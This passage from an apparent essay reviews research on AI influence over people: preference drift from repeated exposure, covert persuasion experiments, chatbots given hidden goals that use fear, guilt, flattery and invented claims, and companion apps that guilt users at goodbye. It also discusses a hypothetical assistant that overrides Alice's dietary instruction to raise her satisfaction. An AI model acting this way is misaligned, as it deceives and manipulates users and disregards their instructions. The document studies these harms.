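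After the month, people who had used the warm versions were also about 5 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to think that AI systems really are conscious. A single session did not have this effect. The researchers had set the model's warmth at random, so it gave participants very little evidence about whether AI systems in general are conscious. This change looks more like the toothpaste case than the listening tests.

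This affects the feedback that developers train on. If they ask people to rate warm and cool models after a single conversation, the ratings will show the 11-point lead but not how it shrinks over repeated conversations. Warmth can also put pressure on people within a conversation, but that effect is separate from repetition.

### A rule for drifting preferences

To predict where repeated recommendations lead, one needs a rule for how each of them moves a person. Curmei and colleagues propose such rules for recommender systems, based on effects that psychologists have established in experiments. They represent a person by a list of numbers, one for each feature, and an item by another such list. Multiplying the two feature by feature and adding up the results gives the person's rating, which is how we worked out the value of headphones to Lena. Their rule for mere exposure is:

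new preference = old preference + γ × (item shown − old preference)

Each showing moves the person's weights a fixed fraction γ of the way toward the item shown. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the logo scores 0 for sound and 1 for prestige. Lena starts with a weight of 0.8 on sound and 0.2 on prestige. The first showing changes her weight on sound by 0.1 × (0 − 0.8), which lowers it to 0.72, and raises her weight on prestige to 0.28. This puts B narrowly ahead after one showing.

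Curmei and colleagues model hedonic adaptation in the same way, as a pull back toward a fixed baseline. If we give this pull the same strength as the exposure and take Lena's original weights as the baseline, she ends up somewhere quite different:

| Times Lena has seen the logo | Weight on sound, exposure only | B's lead | Weight on sound, with a pull back to baseline | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
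| 0 | 0.80 | −0.2 | 0.80 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.4 |

Without the pull, Lena almost stops caring how her headphones sound, which is implausible. With it, she settles at a weight of 0.4. If the assistant stops showing her the logo, the pull alone brings her back to preferring A after 20 more steps. What she learned from listening tests should not wear off this way, although she might forget it. So one way to distinguish drift from learning is to stop the exposure and see whether the earlier preference returns.

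Curmei and colleagues present their rules as a starting point. They ran simulations and did not fit the rules to real users. Their exposure rule treats seeing an item and using it alike, and it does not model the decline in liking that laboratory experiments find after many showings. Because the rule changes Lena's weights, it predicts that she will want prestigious speakers too, although familiarity with one logo gives no reason to expect that.

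The simulations show a problem with judging recommenders by the usual scores. One simulated system kept recommending items in whatever direction the user's preferences had just moved. By shifting preferences this way, it beat a standard system on both engagement and the diversity of what people consumed.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The worry about slow drift is that nudges too small to notice add up. Until recently there was little direct evidence on whether this happens with chatbots. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which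 the AI openly tried to persuade them.

| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of two months of covert argument. Timing may explain part of the gap, since an effect spread over eight weeks has had time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of one persuasive conversation remained a month later. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would be left, still roughly four times the covert effect.

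The covert effect may also be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04, larger than the estimated effect. By the same calculation, a true effect much above 0.12 would be unlikely. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large drift on this issue over this period, but it cannot rule out a small one. A shift of one percentage point would matter in a close election if a widely used chatbot produced it in everyone.

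Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for people who never ask a chatbot about politics, but those who do ask may start the persuasive conversation themselves.

Eight days before the experiment appeared, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, we should see its effects in the world, and he found no evidence of them. This is a reasonable argument against sudden, large effects, but a weaker one against drift, because nobody can see a shift of one point over two months without a comparison group.

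The evidence on social media feeds is mixed. A team led by Andrew Guess moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 American election. Users saw different posts and spent less time on the platforms, but the team detected no effect on polarization. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported that showing people on X more or fewer hostile partisan posts for about ten days moved their feelings toward the other party by roughly 2 points out of 100. On these measures, a feed's content seems to matter more than whether an algorithm orders it.

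None of these experiments tests Lena's case well. The covert chatbot offered arguments, and only when the policy came up, whereas a shopping assistant can put a logo on every page. The participants also already had a view on the policy. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, choosing something changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain, and repetition likewise had the most effect on odours that people had no strong feelings about. Most shoppers probably care less about a brand of headphones than voters do about economic policy, so their tastes may drift more easily.

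It is also unclear from the attitude scores whether beliefs or basic preferences changed. To test whether tastes drift, researchers would need to randomize how often people see an unfamiliar brand over several months. During those months and for some months afterward, they would ask questions that hold the facts fixed, with and without the brand's name.

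## Emotional pressure

A chatbot can also influence people by making them feel afraid, guilty or sorry for someone. Such appeals are not always non-rational, because a feeling can fit the facts even though it is not itself evidence. Fear presents something as dangerous, guilt presents the person as having done wrong, and pity presents someone as suffering. Philosophers call an emotion apt when what it presents is true. Someone who walks along a cliff edge without fear may be missing a danger that a frightened walker notices.

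Suppose Tom takes sleeping pills and asks a chatbot whether he can drink wine with dinner. The chatbot replies that combining alcohol with these pills can stop a person's breathing, says how often this happens, and describes a woman who died that way. This frightens Tom, and he doesn't drink the wine. He had already read about the danger in the pills' leaflet, so he has learned little, and he wanted to stay alive all along. The story made him pay attention to a danger he knew about but was ignoring, or in Dietrich and List's terms, it made the danger salient to him.

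The feeling should also be about as strong as the danger warrants, and a story alone is a poor guide to how large the danger is. One death is consistent with a risk of one in a hundred or one in ten million. Stating the rate helps, though there is no scale for how much fear a risk of one in ten thousand warrants.

### Four tests on one warning

Philosophers have proposed several tests of manipulation. Here are four versions of the chatbot's reply to Tom, and how each fares.

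| What the chatbot does | Does it bypass his reason? | Does the feeling fit the facts? | Does it make refusing costly? | Does it hide its aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the accurate warning | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the same warning about pills that are harmless with wine | Arguably | No | No | No |
| Says that it will be hurt if he drinks, and repeats this until he agrees | Arguably | No | Yes | No |
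| Gives the accurate warning because its owner sells alcohol-free wine | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the literal sense, influence bypasses a person's reason only if it works no matter what the person thinks, as repetition may. Tom thinks about what he hears in all four cases, and after the false alarm he may even reason well from a bad starting point. Many people who use this test therefore loosen it to say that manipulation weakens a person's reasoning or gives them something faulty to reason from.

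On the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, manipulation induces a faulty mental state, which could be a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation. This explains what is wrong with the false alarm and with the chatbot's claim to be hurt, since Tom does the chatbot no wrong by having a glass of wine and has no reason to feel guilty. But a fitting emotion can still mislead. If every brand of sleeping pill is equally dangerous with alcohol and the chatbot warns only about a rival's brand, Tom's fear of that brand is fitting, but he will wrongly conclude that the others are safer. The condition that an assistant's choice of evidence should not mislead applies to frightening evidence too.

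The pressure test is whether the speaker makes it unpleasant to say no. Someone who warns Tom about the pills is describing a danger that exists whether or not anyone mentions it. Pressure adds an unpleasant consequence that comes from the speaker, such as ten more pleading messages. This test detects open and truthful badgering, which the other tests may miss. It also flags a doctor who says she will not renew the prescription if Tom keeps drinking, and she may be right to say it. So we also have to ask whether the speaker is entitled to impose the consequence.

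Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as hidden influence. By their test, the chatbot that works for the wine seller is the suspicious one, even though its warning is true. It hides its aim, while the chatbot that says it will be hurt does not. If Tom discovers the motive, he has a reason to check the warning, but if it holds up, he has the same reason as before to skip the wine. A hidden aim keeps people from discounting what they hear, but it does not make good evidence bad.

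The most useful test of whether Tom's change came through reasons is whether the feeling fits the situation. The pressure test supplements it for cases where he simply gives in. Whether he is later glad of the warning is a separate matter.

### Measuring the process and the outcome

In 2024 Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues proposed a framework for generative AI that separates manipulation from rational persuasion. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goals and gives relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation as harmful, so their term is narrower than "non-rational influence". They also count both manipulation and rational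 persuasion as persuasion, whereas Simon contrasts persuasion with manipulation.

The framework distinguishes two harms. Process harm is disrespect for someone's ability to decide, and it occurs even if the attempt to influence them fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the two harms separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). For the process, they counted how many of a model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. For the outcome, they measured changes in what people said and did.

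The nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health supplements. About a third of the participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to pursue a covert goal using specific manipulative cues. Another third talked with the same model, but it was told to pursue a covert goal without deceiving anyone or inventing information. The rest read static cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could, for example, sign a petition or give up part of a bonus to invest it or to try a supplement.

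In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies contained a cue when the model was told to use them, and 8.8 percent did when it was not. The effects on people differed much less between the two versions. On policy, both versions moved people more than the cards did on most measures, and neither was clearly more effective than the other. In finance, the version told to use cues was better at strengthening a view people already leaned toward, but no better at reversing a view or getting people to invest their bonus. On health, the version without those instructions strengthened people's views less often than the cards did.

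Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, while those in which it maligned some group or made people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. None of the cues had a significant association with behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues did not assign the cues to conversations at random, so these results do not show that fear appeals reduce belief change. The model may have tried to frighten people when they were already resisting.

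The counts are also limited as evidence about reasons because an appeal to fear can be apt. They are informative only if whoever does the counting separates accurate warnings from exaggerated ones. Even recognising tactics is hard. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers labelled the same 100 chatbot replies by tactic and incentive. Their agreement was only moderate, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to find their cues, but they had fewer categories and checked the model against 5,401 human annotations.

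It is also hard to tell whether participants' beliefs or preferences changed. The finance question comes closest to isolating belief because it set the goal. It asked people to divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one to maximise profit over five years, so a new answer suggests a new belief about the funds. Ratings of a policy or a supplement mix beliefs with what people care about. People in India were more willing to act on policy and health than people elsewhere, although their views had strengthened less.

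The cards were one-sided, like the model, but contained different information. A model that answers questions for at least five rounds can cover much more than six cards, so people may simply have learned more from it. Comparing the two versions of the model is more useful because both had covert goals. However, only one was instructed not to invent things, so a difference between them could come from false claims as well as emotional pressure.

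### Hidden goals in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests for advice about work, money, privacy, health and relationships. They asked 1,035 people in the US and the UK to choose a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot and to rate, from 0 to 100, how true they thought a related statement was. Participants then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds and rated the statement again.

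Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive, either harmful or prosocial, and the rest had none. If someone says they feel alone, for instance, a chatbot with a harmful incentive might present itself as the only place to turn so that the person depends on it. One with a prosocial incentive might encourage them to see friends. Half of all the chatbots knew the person's background, values and personality.

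| Chatbot's incentive | Average shift toward it, chatbot without a profile of the person | Average shift toward it, chatbot with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |

Shifts with the neutral chatbots averaged 1.4 points. The profile made no detectable difference, which is consistent with the small effect of tailoring in the British political experiments.

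Shen and colleagues suggest that people's ratings had more room to move toward the harmful statements because people initially resisted those and already largely agreed with the prosocial ones. This difference alone may explain why harmful influence looks stronger here. Comparing people whose ratings started equally far from the end of the scale would test this.

The harmful and the prosocial chatbots drew on the same list of 17 tactics, which included fear, guilt, shame, flattery, pity and false scarcity, and human raters judged both kinds more manipulative than the neutral ones. Yet only the harmful chatbots moved people, so these tactics do not move people toward every goal a chatbot might have. To find out how much the tactics add, an experiment would have to give two chatbots the same harmful goal and let only one use them.

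The shift was in people's ratings of whether a statement was true, which are reports of belief. These ratings are also noisy, changing by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, far more than the net shift toward any incentive. Shen and colleagues had no group that received the harmful chatbot's information without the pressure, because the neutral chatbots gave their usual advice.

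Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared chatbots close to the two that such an experiment would need. They asked 233 people to play a user with a stated problem. In the financial scenarios, the user had certain requirements and a budget and was choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or a place to buy clothes. In the emotional scenarios, the user faced low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend or criticism at work. Each scenario had four options. The researchers designed one to be best and three to be harmful, such as a product with hidden subscription fees, or blaming oneself for the quarrel.

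Participants rated the options, talked with a chatbot for at least ten rounds and rated the options again. One chatbot tried to help. Another had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best option. A third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological strategies.

| Chatbot | Financial: switched to a harmful option | Financial: switched to the best option | Emotional: switched to a harmful option | Emotional: switched to the best option |
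|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The figures for the financial scenarios in the paper's abstract are slightly different, at 62.3 percent for the hidden goal and 35.8 percent for the neutral chatbot.)

The list of strategies did not visibly raise these rates. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. But the chatbot without the list could invent its own tactics, so the result does not show that people would have followed calm, factual advice to the same harmful option. The experiment also had only roughly 39 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest difference.

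Most of the emotional pressure was pleasant. In the emotional scenarios, the strategic chatbot tried to make the user feel good in 45.8 percent of its replies and guilty in 5.1 percent. More than three quarters of the people who talked with the manipulative chatbots found them helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13 percent of people who talked with the plain manipulative chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29 percent of those who talked with the strategic one.

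The ratings in this experiment are derived preferences for the options. Each scenario specified what the user needed, so people's own basic preferences had less room than usual to affect the ratings. Those who moved to a harmful product probably came to believe that it met the need, or let the chatbot persuade them that the budget mattered less. Everyone saw the same description of the options, so this experiment comes closer than the others to holding the facts fixed. But the manipulative chatbots then added claims that the neutral one did not, and some of those claims were invented.

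### Revealing the pressure

If influence works because it is hidden, revealing it should weaken it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests this with a chatbot adapted from the harmful one that Shen and colleagues used. All 488 participants sought advice from the chatbot, which steered them toward a harmful goal. After its third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic, and could open an explanation of how the tactic worked and which incentive it might serve.

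People's ratings moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal without the notices and 3.3 points with them. People who saw the notices also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, but their stated willingness to act on its advice fell less sharply. Fewer than one in twenty of their messages challenged its motives, while more than a quarter argued with its claims.

The 12-point gap is solid evidence that people discount influence when they can see it. The size of each shift is harder to interpret because the researchers offered people topics on which they had reported low belief and confidence, and answers picked for being unusually low tend to rise a little when people answer again. That could account for some of the 3.3 points that remained.

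The experiment also doesn't show that people discounted by the right amount. The notices may have made them distrust sound advice along with the manipulation. Testing the same notices on people who talked with an honest chatbot would show how much of the 12 points was general suspicion. The notices also relied on software that read the chatbot's plan for each reply. An app on someone's phone wouldn't have access to that plan and would have to infer the tactics from the text, which the researchers had found unreliable.

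People again changed how true they said a statement was. Both groups faced the same persuader with the same incentives, so the information was closer to equal than in the other studies. But the chatbot pressured both groups, so the comparison isolates the effect of concealment rather than pressure.

### Guilt at the goodbye

Emotional pressure can also change what people do without changing their opinions. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. The chatbot tried to keep the conversation going after about two in five of these farewells. Some replies expressed hurt that the user was leaving so soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a photograph.

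The researchers then reproduced these replies in experiments with more than 3,000 American adults. Compared with an ordinary farewell, the manipulative replies increased people's activity in the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, but enjoyment did not. The role of anger suggests that some people stayed to object. The replies also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to leave the app for good.

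This is a change in behaviour, and nothing suggests that people came to care more about the chatbot for its own sake. It happens within one conversation, unlike the dependence that can grow with use. The comparison with an ordinary farewell also nearly holds information constant, at least for the replies that express hurt, because neither they nor a plain "goodbye" contain anything relevant to whether the user should go to bed. A user who leaves politely has done nothing wrong, so guilt at leaving does not fit the facts. The hint about a photograph is less clear, because it gives the user a reason of sorts to stay, and that reason is bad mainly if there is no photograph worth seeing.

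### The European rule

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as to reason if the system is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to weigh it and choose. According to the Act's recitals, a technique can be manipulative even if people are aware of it but still cannot resist it.

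The accurate warning to Tom is therefore lawful persuasion. The warning that secretly serves a wine seller isn't open, as the law requires, but it probably escapes the ban because drinking less does nobody significant harm. An expression of hurt that keeps someone on an app for a few more minutes would usually escape it for the same reason. Akbulut and colleagues measured lesser harms, partly because inflicting serious ones in an experiment would be unethical and partly because small harms to many people can add up. The ban also requires a distorted decision, so it may miss the cases that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* warned about, where preferences change before behaviour does.

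To show that people would not have made a decision without pressure, researchers need to compare them with people who have the same information but are not pressured. None of the experiments with advice-giving chatbots included such a group. To add one, researchers could list every factual claim the manipulative chatbot makes, remove the false ones, and have another chatbot present the rest calmly to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

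## Would the person endorse the change, knowing the facts and its cause?

An experiment with such a group would show how much pressure changes people's decisions on average, but not whether any one of them minds. Lena may have come to prefer headphones B because of forty logos and be quite happy about it. To find out, someone has to ask her, and her answer means little unless she knows what happened. We can turn this into a test with three steps:

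1. Give her the relevant facts, including any that the assistant left out.
2. Tell her what caused the change.
3. Ask whether she would keep it.

Suppose Lena came to believe that B sounds better because the assistant made up a listening test. When she hears how B did in real tests, she drops that belief and goes back to A, so there is no change left for her to endorse or reject. The same happens if the assistant showed her only the three favourable reviews out of ten and she now sees the other seven.

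Now suppose that Lena's beliefs are all true, but forty showings of the logo have made her care more about prestige and less about sound. She already knows the facts about the headphones, so she learns something new only when she hears that the manufacturer paid for the showings and that people tend to grow fonder of a brand they see often. She might then be annoyed and want her old priorities back. Or she might say that she enjoys owning B and doesn't care how that came about, in which case she endorses the change even though it wasn't information-driven.

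The person should hear the facts before the cause, because people who hear about the cause first may judge the facts by it. In the experiment on economic misconceptions in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, compared with 1.20 points among those who saw no warning. Among participants who had held the misconception strongly, 22 percent gave it up completely with the warning, compared with 34 percent without it. Lena might likewise dismiss a genuine listening test if she first heard who was paying the assistant.

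### Where the test comes from

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly and has no personal stake. In 1979 Richard Brandt applied a similar idea to a single person's desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A man who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his aversion this way.

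In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the informed self acts more like an advisor. On this account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want for them in their actual situation. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want himself to drink clear fluids instead.

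Knowing the facts about the options is not enough to judge whether a change in a person's concerns is legitimate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this point about AI systems that aim to satisfy informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the facts. Such a system can help someone who is finding out what she wanted all along. But informed preferences may also change, through drift, deliberate effort or a transforming event, and then the system's designers need a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

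In 1991, John Christman proposed a test of whether a desire is a person's own, based on how she came to have it. Roughly, the desire is hers if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Christman added that she must be able to think clearly about herself, because a hypnotised person's failure to resist does not show that the desire is her own. He later replaced resistance with alienation, asking whether she would feel estranged from the desire when she reflects on how she got it, which is close to asking whether she would keep it.

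Ammann, cited in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also judges a change of values by the process and not by whether the new values are good. The main consideration is how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or reverse it. Someone who suspects there is something in jazz and spends weeks listening closely is in charge of the process, while someone drugged by a cult until they love jazz is not. Ammann finds it harder to classify a person whose recommender system shows him one jazz video after another until he is obsessed. On this account, it also matters whether the person could have stopped the process while it was happening, which the three steps leave out. Lena could have closed the app, but only if she had noticed that the logos were affecting her.

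### Problems with perfect information

Learning facts can itself change a person's preferences non-rationally, an objection Allan Gibbard raised to Brandt in 1990. Vividly imagining what is happening in the other guests' stomachs might spoil a dinner party, but it reveals no reason against having dinner with friends. Similarly, a close-up film of the earwax inside used headphones might put Lena off headphones altogether. Even if everything in the film were true, it would be odd to conclude that she never really wanted headphones.

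One reply is to give her the same facts in several forms. If she loses interest after the film but not after reading the same information in a sentence, the film's effect came from its vividness. The plain version is not always better, though. Tom ignored the leaflet's warning about mixing wine with sleeping pills until a chatbot described a woman who had died of it, and his response to the story was more sensible. But if a change depends on one way of presenting the facts, the person's approval is weak evidence that the facts support it.

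In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a deeper problem for theories like Railton's. To advise someone on how to live, the fully informed advisor would have to know what it is like to live each possible life. Sobel pointed out that some lives depend on not knowing the others. Someone who has lived in many ways cannot find out what it is like to be Amish and to have known nothing else. If she tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones, and if she forgets each before starting the next, she cannot compare them. Rosati added that anyone who absorbed all this knowledge would be so different from the original person that it is unclear why her advice should have any authority.

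The three-step test can avoid most of this objection because it concerns one change at a time. Lena can say whether she minds caring about a logo without having lived every life, as long as she knows how the two products sound, what they cost and how she came to like one of them. The objection still applies to changes that reshape most of what a person knows and cares about, such as falling in love for the first time, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that a person's own judgment gives no unique answer in these cases, because she might be happy whichever way she went.

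### Alice and the assistant that soothes her

An influence can also change a person so that they approve of it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her instruction and soothes her. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though at the start this outcome would have horrified her.

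Suppose we put Alice through the three steps. We explain what the food is doing to her health, and she says she knows and that it's worth it. We explain that the assistant talked her out of worrying because satisfied users raised its score, and she says she is grateful. She would keep the change. Sunstein recalls the last lines of Orwell's *1984*, in which Winston Smith finally loves Big Brother.

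We can make the test more reliable in several ways. If the assistant soothed Alice by telling her that her condition was mild, telling her the facts may bring the worry back. If her calm depends on daily reassurance, we can switch the assistant off for a few months before asking her. We can also use evidence other than her opinion, starting with a blood test. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that designers of AI systems that shape preferences should need independent measures of well-being, in addition to the person's considered approval, disclosure of the influence, and some way to contest and reverse it. The more powerful the influence, the stricter these requirements should be.

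None of these measures settles the question if Alice knows the risk, stays calm without the assistant and no longer cares about her health. Her earlier self would still object, but it is not obvious why the earlier Alice's view should take priority, since the later Alice has to live with the choice of diet.

Soothing someone isn't wrong in itself, either. Suppose Alice's doctors had found nothing wrong and her worries kept her from eating with friends. A therapist who calmed her down would be doing her a favour, and she would be right to be glad afterwards. The two versions differ in whether her worry fitted the facts, but we can't tell that from her approval, because she approves of being soothed in both.

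This makes it hard to detect bad influence by how people feel about their new views. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on disempowerment in real-world use of language models, includes a rubric for identifying when an AI system has distorted someone's value judgments. The rubric excludes "genuine moral learning", in which users reflect on the system's perspective, integrate it thoughtfully, and feel that the new view authentically represents their values. Alice feels that way about her new view, but to tell whether she reflected on it, we would need to look at her conversations with the assistant. The rubric is therefore more useful when the person applying it considers how the view changed as well as how the user feels about it now.

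### Judging before, judging after, or both

Policymakers who use nudges, which steer people by the way options are presented without forbidding any of them, have met the same problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, considers whether this should mean their judgment before the nudge or after it. Two of his examples can be set beside Alice and a man named Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit:

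| Person | Change | Would approve beforehand | Approves afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted | Wants to quit smoking but can't, until he sees graphic pictures on cigarette packets | Yes | Yes |
| Jonathan | Likes phoning while he drives, until vivid warnings put him off | No | Yes |
| Alice | Wants to eat well, until her assistant soothes her worries | No | Yes |
| Derek | Dreams of being a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life | Yes | No |

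The pictures influence Ted largely by being unbearable to look at, which is at least partly non-rational, but his case is easy because he welcomes the influence throughout. Jonathan and Alice are harder. Most people would say that Jonathan's change is good and Alice's is bad. Relying on the person's judgment afterwards accepts both changes, which is wrong for Alice. Relying on their judgment beforehand rejects both, which is wrong for Jonathan. Requiring approval at both times also rejects both, so it protects Alice but leaves Jonathan on the phone. Jonathan and Alice give the same answers before and after, so no rule that looks only at those answers can separate them.

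The rule works better if it uses the judgment the person would have made beforehand with the facts. If Jonathan saw the accident figures before any warnings, he might already agree that he should stop. Alice had the facts at the start and still said no. But this works only if the figures are enough to persuade Jonathan. If he had known them for years and not cared, he would still reject the warnings. The same is true of the reluctant student of mathematics.

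Some people have no earlier judgment to consult. Sunstein imagines Mary, who comes to prefer whichever health plan her insurer enrols her in, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. The insurer therefore can't use her approval to decide which plan to choose. He thinks in such cases one has to look directly at her welfare, or at what informed people pick when they choose actively. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) adds that a nudge may take something from a person like Mary even if she is happy with the result. Someone torn between law and another career could settle the matter by deciding what kind of person to be, and a nudge toward law may mean she never makes that decision.

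Later approval may also be unstable. In an example from Sunstein, a patient named Thomas has to decide whether to have a risky operation and accepts whatever his doctor recommends. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, presents the objection that Thomas approves only while he sees the options as his doctor described them. If he reads a website that stresses the opposite considerations just before the operation, he may wish he had refused. We could therefore ask people more than once, describing the options differently each time, and give less weight to approval that changes with the description.

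One could weigh the earlier and later selves against each other instead of choosing between them. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have written at length about what changing values mean for rational choice but little about what they mean for autonomy. His approach to rational choice gives some weight to the values a person holds at different times. Applied to influence, this approach can favour soothing someone only because the soothing is more effective. Suppose Alice rates the outcome at −10 beforehand and +6 afterwards, and both ratings count equally. The average is −2, so the assistant should not soothe her. If more effective soothing would raise her later rating to +14, the average would be +2, and the assistant should soothe her. To avoid this, one would have to give less weight to values that the influence created, which requires knowing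 whether the influence was legitimate.

A more practical option is to ask people beforehand about the process rather than the outcome. Franklin and colleagues discuss such preferences about how one's preferences change. Alice could have told the assistant, "You may change my mind with evidence about my health, but not by calming me down." Such a rule would have allowed Jonathan's accident figures and stopped the assistant from soothing Alice, without anyone having to predict what either person would end up wanting. But it would depend on the person foreseeing the available methods, and few people would think to rule out, say, autocomplete.

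### When knowing the cause changes nothing

In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments in *Science Advances* on writing with a biased autocomplete tool. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan 2026) describes them in full. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words, which the language model GPT-3.5 wrote to favour such tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete.

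People who wrote with the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Views also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of them who accepted none of its suggestions. The tool moved people more than the list did, and since both gave people nearly the same information, the arguments can't easily explain the difference. However, people may have paid closer attention to suggestions that kept appearing in their own essay than to a list they read once.

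The second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified crops or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4. People who wrote with the tool again moved toward its side, while those who wrote unaided did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected the warning to work. Because the participants were spread over several conditions, the experiment could have missed a small reduction.

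About three quarters of participants who used the autocomplete tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan reports that most rejected the idea that it had influenced them.

Warnings have worked better in conversations than with autocomplete. Labels on a chatbot's manipulative replies removed most of its influence, and the warning about ChatGPT's politics removed some. This may be partly because people can argue with a chatbot, whereas writers read autocomplete suggestions as possible endings for their own sentences. Timing may matter too, since the labels appeared next to the replies they described. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings about autocomplete would have to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work.

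It is also unclear why the writers' views moved. Williams-Ceci mentions three explanations. People may have adjusted their stated attitude to match what they had written. They may have inferred their opinion from their essay, much as a viewer might use a displayed rating as a clue to how much she enjoyed a programme. Or the tool may have made one side's arguments easier to recall. Someone who inferred her opinion from the essay has a reason to reconsider once she learns that the tool helped to shape the essay, but someone who now remembers four good arguments for one side still has those arguments after learning of the bias.

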